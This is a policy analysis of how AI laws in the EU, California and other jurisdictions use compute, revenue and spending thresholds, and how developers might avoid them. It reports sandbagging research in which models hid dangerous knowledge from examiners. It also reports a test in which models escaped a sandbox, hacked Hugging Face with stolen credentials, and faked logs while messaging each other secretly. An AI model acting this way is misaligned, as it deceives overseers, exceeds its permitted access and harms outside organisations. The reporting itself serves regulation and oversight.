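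The revenue test has three weaknesses. SB 53 does not define control, so a developer could argue that an investor with a 45% stake and $50 billion in revenue is not an affiliate. A developer with ample funding but little revenue stays below the $500 million threshold however much it spends on training. And because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes the threshold during 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028.

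The affiliates rule combines related companies' revenue but not their training compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company continues training it with another 6 × 10^25. If inherited compute counts, as Curl believes, the second subsidiary is a frontier developer. If only a company's own compute counts, neither subsidiary is, and the revenue test never applies. California could argue that one subsidiary was acting for the other, or rely on the act's instruction to interpret it liberally. Adding the words "together with its affiliates" to the compute test would remove the doubt.

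Under the EU definition, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If a sales company commissions a model from a sister company and markets it, the sales company is the provider. But if the sister company that trained the model first supplies it to an independent business in the EU, the sister company is the provider. In both cases, the compute total is counted for the model, whichever company is the provider, and the systemic-risk duties do not depend on revenue.

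Related companies might still try to use the one-third rule for independent modifiers. The guidelines do not mention corporate groups, but a subsidiary following its parent's plan would struggle to present itself as independent.

The choice of provider could matter more for penalties. The 3% maximum fine is calculated on the provider's worldwide turnover, so a group with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. For a subsidiary with €100 million, the maximum would be the alternative €15 million if the parent's turnover didn't count. In competition cases the Commission can look to the whole corporate group, and it would probably try to do the same here, but the Act's provision on these fines doesn't expressly mention parent companies.

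### What one regulator could tell another

A report made in one jurisdiction can help regulators in another. If California's officials saw a compute figure of 1.2 × 10^26 in an EU notification, they would know the model was above their threshold. A figure of 8 × 10^25 would be less conclusive, because the EU lets providers leave out recomputed activations. Including them could bring the total to nearly 1.1 × 10^26.

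California's published reports don't give compute, but a developer that publishes one has in effect admitted that its model took more than 10^26 operations, at least ten times the EU threshold. If that developer has not notified the European Commission, the Commission can notice this without an information-sharing agreement.

Confidential details are harder to exchange. Article 78 of the AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to share them with regulators outside the EU where the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. It's unclear how readily this would extend to a US state. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show other governments that a model was above the EU threshold or designated by the Commission, but not how far above the threshold it was.

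SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It does not provide for passing them to foreign regulators, and it exempts them from public-records requests. Neither law therefore creates a routine exchange of compute figures, which a regulator would need to total the compute from training divided between countries.

An international body could eventually fill that role. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal for a body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway led and 20 other countries signed. But the US government opposes international regulation of AI, and most of the developers whose compute figures would matter are American.

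## Rules that catch a model below the number

The EU can bring a model under its heaviest duties even if the model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, because the EU AI Act uses compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities. SB 53 uses compute to define a frontier model, so California cannot do the same for a model below 10^26 FLOP.

### What the EU presumption does

In the European Commission's published text, Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

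The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof. The provider must show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is an exception, while the Commission must show that a model below it is as capable as the leading models. A developer that trims its training run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP shifts the burden to the Commission while hardly changing the model.

A provider that keeps its model below the compute threshold has not necessarily escaped the duty to notify. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires notification within two weeks once a model meets the capability test, and compute is only one way of meeting it. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article lists the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as alternatives. On that reading, a provider whose distilled model matched the best on the market would have to notify the Commission even at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.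 But the Act names no benchmark or passing score, so the Commission would struggle to prove that the provider should have known its model met the test.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. These arguments must concern the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported, and the model then stays classified as posing systemic risk.

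This right should become more useful with time. When the largest runs exceed 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by ordinary methods is probably well behind the most advanced, and its provider can honestly say so. But the right also gives providers an incentive to make their models look weak in tests.

### Designation below 10^25

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the main test, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists seven:

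- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which cost, training time or energy use can also indicate
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no weights and no minimum score, so a developer can't keep a model out of the class just because it does badly on one criterion. Several criteria can also detect capabilities gained through methods that lower training compute. A student model may have few parameters and a modest compute total, but its test results would reflect what it learned from its teacher. A model that relies on long reasoning or outside software when used would show this in its autonomy and tool use, which the European Commission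 says can be decisive in a designation.

The only number in the annex concerns reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption covers only one criterion and does not by itself put the model in the class. A provider could keep the count down by selling through a few large resellers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download without registering. Neither would reduce the model's use, so the Commission would have to estimate its reach another way.

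The reference to the most advanced models creates a larger difficulty. At the faster rate of drift given earlier, a model just below the threshold will tend to match the best models of about fifteen months before, so the Commission could not easily call its capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced. It would have to rely on the model's impact, which may be small if the model is new and has few users. Designation therefore best suits an unusually efficient or distilled model that has caught up, or a very popular one.

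For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the heavier duties also appear to start only when the Commission designates it, whereas they apply to other models as soon as they cross that threshold. A developer that stays below it may therefore be able to sell its model for months without a systemic-risk assessment.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated is in a worse position than one that notified the Commission. It can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but not until six months after the decision, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

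### Alerts, and what the Commission has done so far

The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that nobody has reported. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter, after informing the board of national representatives.

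Suspicion is a low standard, and the experts can meet it without the developer's compute figure. Surprisingly good test results might be enough if the developer hasn't notified the Commission about the model. But a suspicion only leads to an investigation, and the Commission still has to justify any designation.

There is no public record of an alert from the scientific panel, or of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's members took office in June 2026 and on 23 November were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects. By then they had contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents.

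The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, says the office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. If the office holds to that, a provider whose model is just below 10^25 FLOP could not rely on its compute total alone to show that the model doesn't meet those criteria.

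Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated outside experts to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk. But developers can only guess how strong the evidence must be until the Commission designates a model below the threshold.

### California's fixed definition

SB 53 contains no rebuttable presumption, and it gives the state no power to designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model. Even if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations were the most capable in the world, the state could not demand the report required for a frontier model.

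The fixed definition lets a company work out in advance whether the law covers it, without predicting how an official will read its test results. It also lets the state punish a violation without first arguing about what "most advanced" means, and it protects a developer from being in breach because a small model unexpectedly does well. The drawback is that a developer can lawfully avoid the rules completely by keeping a very capable model below the threshold. In the EU such a model could still be designated, but in California the developer stays outside the rules until the legislature changes the law.

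### Spending tests

A law could base its threshold on spending as well as operations. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would cover a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for foundation models over 12 months, including at least $5 million on a single model. At the chip prices used earlier, $5 million buys roughly 2.4 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the bill could cover a developer whose models were all well below the EU and California thresholds, as long as its total spending reached $100 million.

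A rule that counts a company's total spending makes some kinds of splitting pointless. If a developer spent $35 million on each of three models, none would come near 10^26 FLOP, but the total of $105 million would put the developer above Michigan's spending threshold, even if it called the models unrelated.

A developer could game the test by spreading out its spending or by lowering the price it pays for computing. If it planned to spend $150 million over nine months, it could spread the work evenly over 19 months and never exceed $95 million in any 12, but ten extra months would be a long delay in a fast-moving market. Prices are easier to adjust. A developer that needs 60 million chip-hours would pay $120 million at $2 an hour, but only $54 million if it rented the chips from a sister company at 90 cents. An investor could also supply computing in exchange for shares, which leaves no obvious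 bill. A law can counter discounted rentals and share deals by valuing all computing at a published market price, as New York's original RAISE Act did.

A spending threshold also becomes outdated, and faster than a compute threshold, because better chips reduce the price of each operation as well. The large developers will stay above the threshold because they keep spending more, but a newcomer can reach a given capability for less every year. Michigan's bill would not cover a small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million, which is far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

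### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the developer instead of the model. Their rules would cover companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustrative threshold. They argue that a compute threshold for single models is a poor guide now that developers gain so much from reasoning and other methods besides pretraining. They add that many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it uses models internally and protects its research secrets.

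If a company's total spending puts it above the threshold, almost every form of avoidance is pointless. The company would have the same duties even if it split a run, distilled a large model into a small one, or kept its best system unreleased. A regulator would not need to decide whether three specialist models were really one model or whether an abandoned run counted. Total spending also includes research outside final training runs.

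According to figures that Denain and Wu collected, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about five times the illustrative threshold of $1 billion. Z.ai and MiniMax, which both train capable models, each spent less than a quarter of that amount in a year, and would probably still have been below the threshold with salaries added. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary technology firms would not cover these two companies, and lowering it to $200 million would bring in companies that spend heavily on warehouse robots or advertising software.

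Developers near the spending threshold could reclassify some of their spending. An engineer's work on a chatbot could count as research or as product maintenance, and the company's accountants decide which. A developer could also pay an independent laboratory for finished work, so that the research appears in the laboratory's accounts, or place a project in a joint venture that no partner controls. Rules on affiliates would cover subsidiaries but not truly independent contractors. These methods would do little for a company far above the threshold, because it would have to hide most of its business.

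### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. They would catch a model regardless of how much compute its developer had used, and drift would not affect them if the law fixed the level of ability. The EU already uses capability as its legal test, but without a set procedure or score.

A developer can easily produce a weak result, because it usually runs the tests or at least prepares the model for them. It could test the model without tools, limit it to short answers or allow only one attempt. A test that suppressed lengthy reasoning could badly understate the abilities of a model such as OpenAI's o1. The developer could also test an early version and finish training afterwards.

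A developer could also deceive examiners with a model that performs below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their general scores. They also trained models to hide such knowledge unless the user supplied a password, so an examiner without it would have seen a harmless model. Doing this to mislead a regulator would be evasion, and in the EU it would expose the provider to fines for supplying misleading information.

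Independent testers with full access could make all of this harder by trying many prompts and briefly retraining the model to see whether hidden abilities return. That takes time and skilled people, and a regulator can't do it for every small model. Capability tests also can't give early warning the way a planned compute total can, so they work best on models that a lower compute or spending threshold has already picked out.

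### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress combines compute with spending, but it would still exclude models below the compute threshold. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that six representatives, three from each party, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and the record lists no later action. The bill grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

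The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts California's approach to compute. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later modifications, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or started to train one. The bill adds two tiers based on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

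| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report with each new frontier model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

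The definition of spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats them in its accounts, so a developer can't shrink the total by relabelling a training run as an experiment. But a company must pass both figures to enter a tier, so a laboratory that spent $8 billion and earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest one. The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. It describes control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would exclude a parent that owns the developer directly.

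Every tier requires a frontier model. A company could spend $10 billion, train ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and have no duties under the bill. Higher spending only increases the duties of companies the bill already covers.

The Commerce Department could not correct this by regulation. It would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but the bill only lets it raise them or leave them unchanged. The bill also requires the department to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds with that aim.

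The bill is much tougher on derived models once the government finds that an emergency exists. The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would also cover any model made by fine-tuning, pruning or merging the original, and any model developed later and trained in substantial part on its outputs. None of these models would need to exceed 10^26 operations. The order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted in concert with them. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

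This is the bill's closest equivalent to the distillation clause that New York removed, and it avoids the problem of adding the teacher's compute to the student's. But a student that the developer finished before the order would not be covered as a derived model, though the Secretary could try to name it separately. An unrelated company that had distilled the model would probably not be bound. The first model must also be a frontier model, so a dangerous system trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could not start the process.

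If the bill passed, states would also lose the power to cover models below the federal threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause bars new state obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and it isn't restricted to developers above 10^26 operations. A state apparently could not require a safety report for a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, even though federal law would not require one either.

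### General anti-avoidance clauses

A developer can avoid any of these tests by staying outside its limits. Some older laws address this with a general clause against arrangements meant to avoid the rule. Two American examples work differently from each other.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" that report, even if the money is legal and no single deposit exceeds the limit. Prosecutors must prove that the customer intended to evade the report, which implies that the customer knew about the reporting rule.

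In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a $160,000 casino debt had bought cashier's cheques at several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge.

Companies must notify the US government of large mergers and wait before completing them. Under 16 CFR 801.90, a noncriminal rule, any transaction or other device used for the purpose of avoiding this duty "shall be disregarded", and the duty depends on the substance of the deal. The government must show that the companies had this purpose, and then show what the substance of the deal was.

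Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business in 2016 shows how this works. Toshiba transferred the voting shares to a specially created company for a token sum, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on them. Canon had not yet formally acquired the business, so the companies did not file before Canon paid. The US authorities treated the arrangement as a scheme to avoid the waiting period, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

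No AI law described here has a general clause of either kind. SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally, which helps when its wording is unclear but does not let them ignore a clear number. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let courts look past corporate structures that affiliated companies had designed to limit their liability, but this would have affected who paid, not whether a model was covered. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also apply to a model's descendants, but they don't treat a run below the threshold as if it were above it.

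The closest wording is in the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates the largest online platforms. Article 13 forbids a company to split up its services to stay below that law's numerical thresholds. The AI Act has no matching article, but the Commission might rely on a general principle against abuse of law that the EU's courts have developed. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had exported starch to Switzerland, collected an EU export subsidy and brought the starch straight back. The Court of Justice held that a company loses such an advantage if it created the conditions for it artificially and the purpose of the rule has not been met. It also held that a penalty would need a clear legal basis. By analogy, the Commission might be able to treat an artificially divided model as one but not to fine the provider for dividing it.

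The table shows how the two American approaches would work with a threshold of 10^26, assuming the bank-style clause would penalize splitting a training effort to avoid a report.

| What the developer does | Bank-style clause | Merger-style clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 and reports neither | An offence if the purpose is proved | One model at 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Trains a model with 9 × 10^25 and arranges for another company to add 2.5 × 10^25 | An offence if the purpose is proved | One model at 1.15 × 10^26 |
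| Trains three specialist models with 9 × 10^25 each | Depends on whether it had planned a single larger model | Probably three models, all below |
| Waits for better algorithms and uses 9.9 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26 | No offence, because nothing was divided | One model at 9.9 × 10^25, below |

A clause of either kind adds little for the split run, because cumulative counting already puts the model above the threshold and the regulator doesn't have to prove why the developer divided the work. The clause is more useful in the second case, where California's law leaves it unclear whether either company is a frontier developer. In the EU, it could deal with a provider that published its synthetic data just before training to exclude the compute used to generate it, or one that built a teacher model for a single student model and kept each below 10^25 FLOP.

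An anti-avoidance clause should not cover a training run that falls below the threshold because it is efficient, even if the developer's emails show that it wanted to avoid the law. Such a run really does use fewer operations, and there is no larger run hidden behind it. A clause that punished motive alone would treat two identical models differently because one developer had written down its reasons. It would also discourage research that reduces the compute needed for training. Efficiency gains are likely to put a much larger number of capable models below a fixed threshold than artificial splitting does, so an anti-avoidance clause can't replace a capability test or a lower threshold.

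Proving purpose would be harder than it is with bank deposits. When a customer makes twelve deposits of $9,500, the pattern itself is evidence of purpose. A developer may train only one or two large models a year, too few to show a similar pattern, and it can usually give a commercial reason for using several sites or stopping early. The merger rule does not specify whether avoidance must be the only purpose, and an AI clause would need to. A workable version might apply when avoiding the threshold was a main purpose and the arrangement left the computation behind the model essentially unchanged. The regulator would still need internal plans, made before legal review, that showed a larger run.

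## Evidence of gaming and the means of detecting it

There is no public evidence that any developer has changed its training to stay below a compute threshold. No company has admitted doing so, no regulator has announced such a finding, and no whistleblower has publicly alleged it. Researchers and policy writers have described several ways to do it, but their examples are hypothetical.

This silence is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the rules are new and give regulators little information about models below the threshold. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU rules until August. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission or explain why it stopped. California's law does not require developers to report a compute figure. The state's Attorney General must publish a summary of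 employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

The known disputes are about other matters. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a new model, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's Attorney General is investigating how OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Even legislators seem unsure whom the law covers. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (transcript in CalMatters, 2026, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*).

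### What staying below is worth

A developer has a reason to train with less compute if the duties that apply above the threshold would be a greater burden than the lost capability. How much capability it loses depends on how far the planned run exceeded the threshold. The table shows what a developer would give up by cutting a run to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimates are based on the relation between compute and prediction error behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule, and on the two rates of algorithmic progress given earlier.

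| Planned run | Cut in compute | Rise in prediction error | Time for better algorithms to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 10% | 1.6% | 3 to 6 weeks |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 34% | 6% | 3 to 5 months |
| 2 × 10^25 | About half | 11% | 5 to 9 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 74% | 22% | 9 to 18 months |

In the top row, error rises by less than the 2% that Pistillo and Villalobos thought they could reliably detect. The developer would also save $1.2 million to $2.3 million in computing at the chip prices used earlier, so even modest compliance costs could make that cut in compute worthwhile. In the bottom row, the developer would fall so far behind its competitors that complying with the duties would have to be very expensive to justify the cut.

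The usual argument against a sharp cut-off is that all the duties begin at once, so a developer just above the threshold can shed them by giving up very little. Dean Ball uses similar reasoning in Hyperdimensional to object to identity checks on cloud customers. California made its own cut-off sharper while SB 53 was before the legislature. A California Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

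The incentive to game the EU threshold is probably strongest for mid-sized developers near it. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, roughly the cost of 10^25 FLOP. He guessed that the French company Mistral was in the second group, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected. When a company of that size trains its first model above 10^25 FLOP, it must set up evaluations, security measures and incident reporting that it may not otherwise need. A larger developer that already has a model above the threshold can reuse most of that work for the next one.

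The stakes are lower in California, where a large frontier developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is less than 1% of what a run of 10^26 FLOP costs at the prices used above, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue have few duties to avoid. A company therefore has little reason to weaken a model to stay outside SB 53. But the low penalty also does little to deter a company from crossing the threshold without reporting it.

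### Looking for bunching

If many developers trimmed their training runs to stay below the threshold, there would be more models than expected just below it and fewer than expected just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to detect undisclosed responses to taxes and regulations.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French companies, which come under many more labour rules when they reach 50 employees. It found an unusually large number of companies with slightly fewer than 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. From this pattern, without interviewing any managers, it inferred that some companies had stayed small because of the rules.

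To run the test on AI models, a researcher would sort them by training compute into narrow bands and fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold. The curve predicts how many models each band near the threshold would contain if developers ignored the law. The measure of bunching is then

excess = Σ (observed models − predicted models)

summed over the bands just below the threshold. A matching shortage just above it would strengthen the case, because it would show where the extra models came from.

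The researcher would need to rule out other explanations, such as developers favouring certain run sizes because they rent chips in standard blocks or like round numbers. The researcher could run the same test at a figure with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^25, or compare models from before and after the rule. Kumar and Manning based their forecast partly on how compute was spread among models from 2017 to 2023, before most developers had any threshold to consider, so a similar method could supply the smooth curve.

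An excess of models just below the threshold is hard to detect because there are so few models. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. If 30 models were spread evenly over the tenfold range above the threshold, and the range were divided into ten bands that each covered a factor of about 1.26, each band would contain three. Suppose that, without gaming, three models would also be expected in the band just below, from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. By chance alone, that band would contain six or more models about 8% of the time and seven or more about 3% of the time. At least four developers would have to trim their runs in the same period before the excess looked convincing, so this test would not detect one or two doing it.

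Uncertain estimates weaken the test further. If an outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of two either way, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. That range spans about six bands, which is enough to hide any cluster of models below the threshold.

Researchers' estimation methods could also hide the pattern. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Suppose a developer uses distillation or better algorithms to get the capability of a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model from 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Its scores would match the larger model's, so the estimate would put it above the threshold, and the test would miss the kind of model it is meant to find. In compiling its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI also looked for those that scored better than models known to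 be just under that figure. This helps find large models but leaves the count just below the threshold less complete.

The EU's AI Office could run the test with better data than outside researchers have. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record their training compute in technical documentation and supply it on request, even for most models below 10^25 FLOP. If the office asked every provider for that figure, it would not have to rely on benchmark scores. Some open-source models are exempt, though, and the number of models would still be small. The results would be most useful for choosing which developers to question, since a developer may have an ordinary reason for stopping at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

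### The Hugging Face break-in and California's law

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The compute threshold may have played no part in that, though some accounts treat the case as a failure of the law's thresholds.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

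The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and at least one unreleased model that was more capable.

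At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 but did not say which threshold he meant. An incident is reportable only if it involves a frontier model and qualifies as a critical safety incident. The $500 million revenue test does not apply here, because any frontier developer must report such incidents, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature.

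In the text of the act, the California Legislature recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
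- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the harm requirement was enough to exclude the break-in from every category except deception.

Deception is a closer fit. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR investigators found OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used, and 700 joined the attack. The law's exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation designed to bring out deception. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing for hacking. The state could have argued that the faked logs were reportable, although it would also have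 had to show that they revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services apparently did not take that view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

It isn't publicly known whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of the models involved. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the harm thresholds, but she was probably referring to compute or revenue, because in the CalMatters transcript she goes on to call the harm requirement a "secondary problem". If she meant compute, her claim conflicts with outside estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that analysts put a few models above 10^26, including recent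 ones from OpenAI and xAI.

On this evidence, lowering the compute threshold would not by itself have made the break-in reportable. The case is also not an example of gaming, since nothing suggests that OpenAI limited a model's training to keep it outside the law's scope.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. He may be right about the kinds of incident the bill covered, but SB 1047 had compute and cost thresholds too, so his claim depends on figures that OpenAI has not published.

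### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

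That definition would remove the need for death, injury or $1 billion in damage, and it appears to fit the Hugging Face break-in. But the amendment would still apply only to frontier models. Unless legislators also changed the compute threshold, a developer would not have to report a similar break-in by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

Anthropic has already described a case that might fall into this gap. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the August hearing that one of the models behind its own break-ins was not a frontier model. She asked whether the threshold should be lower now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Guru may have been using "frontier" loosely, but if she meant the legal definition, her example is better evidence for lowering the compute threshold than anything in OpenAI's case.

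### Who can check a compute figure

Neither the EU nor the United States can independently verify a developer's reported compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the UK, which relies on voluntary cooperation, can't either, and that none of the three could confirm that a developer had declared all its training runs.

The bill that became California's SB 53 would have introduced independent audits in 2030, but legislators removed them. The audits in Illinois will cover only developers subject to its law. A company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold would not have to hire an auditor, so the audits would miss companies that evade the law this way. A regulator needs some evidence from outside the formal reporting process to find them.

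Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available evidence. Providers could raise a warning when a customer's chip-hours reached a set fraction of the number needed to reach a threshold. At 40% of peak speed, an Nvidia H100 would need about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. One provider's records miss chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere, which also makes split workloads hard to detect.

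Electricity use is too coarse a measure to settle a dispute near a threshold. A run of 7 million chip-hours over 90 days needs about 3,250 chips, which draw roughly 2.3 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling and other equipment. That is about 0.2% of the total in a one-gigawatt data centre. An inspector could use power data to find a large undeclared site, but not to tell a run of 9.9 × 10^24 from one of 1.1 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

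Chips could eventually keep a secure count of their own operations. The H100 already has counters that record them, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and they aren't secure against anyone who controls the chip's built-in software. Secure counters would take chip companies an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. Until then, auditors have to work mainly from the developer's own logs.

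### Dean and Larsen's audit

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, contains the most detailed plan for auditing such logs. The plan is meant to verify an agreement to slow AI development, under which companies would shift computing from research to serving customers. But a regulator checking a training total would need many of the same records.

Each company would keep a database of all its computing work, measured in chip-hours. An entry for a research job would record who owned it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any other jobs it started. For work done by a finished model, the entry would also give the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. The company would then estimate how much of its compute went to improving capabilities. In one example, that share is 64%, compared with 19% for serving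 customers and 7% for idle chips.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including it in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

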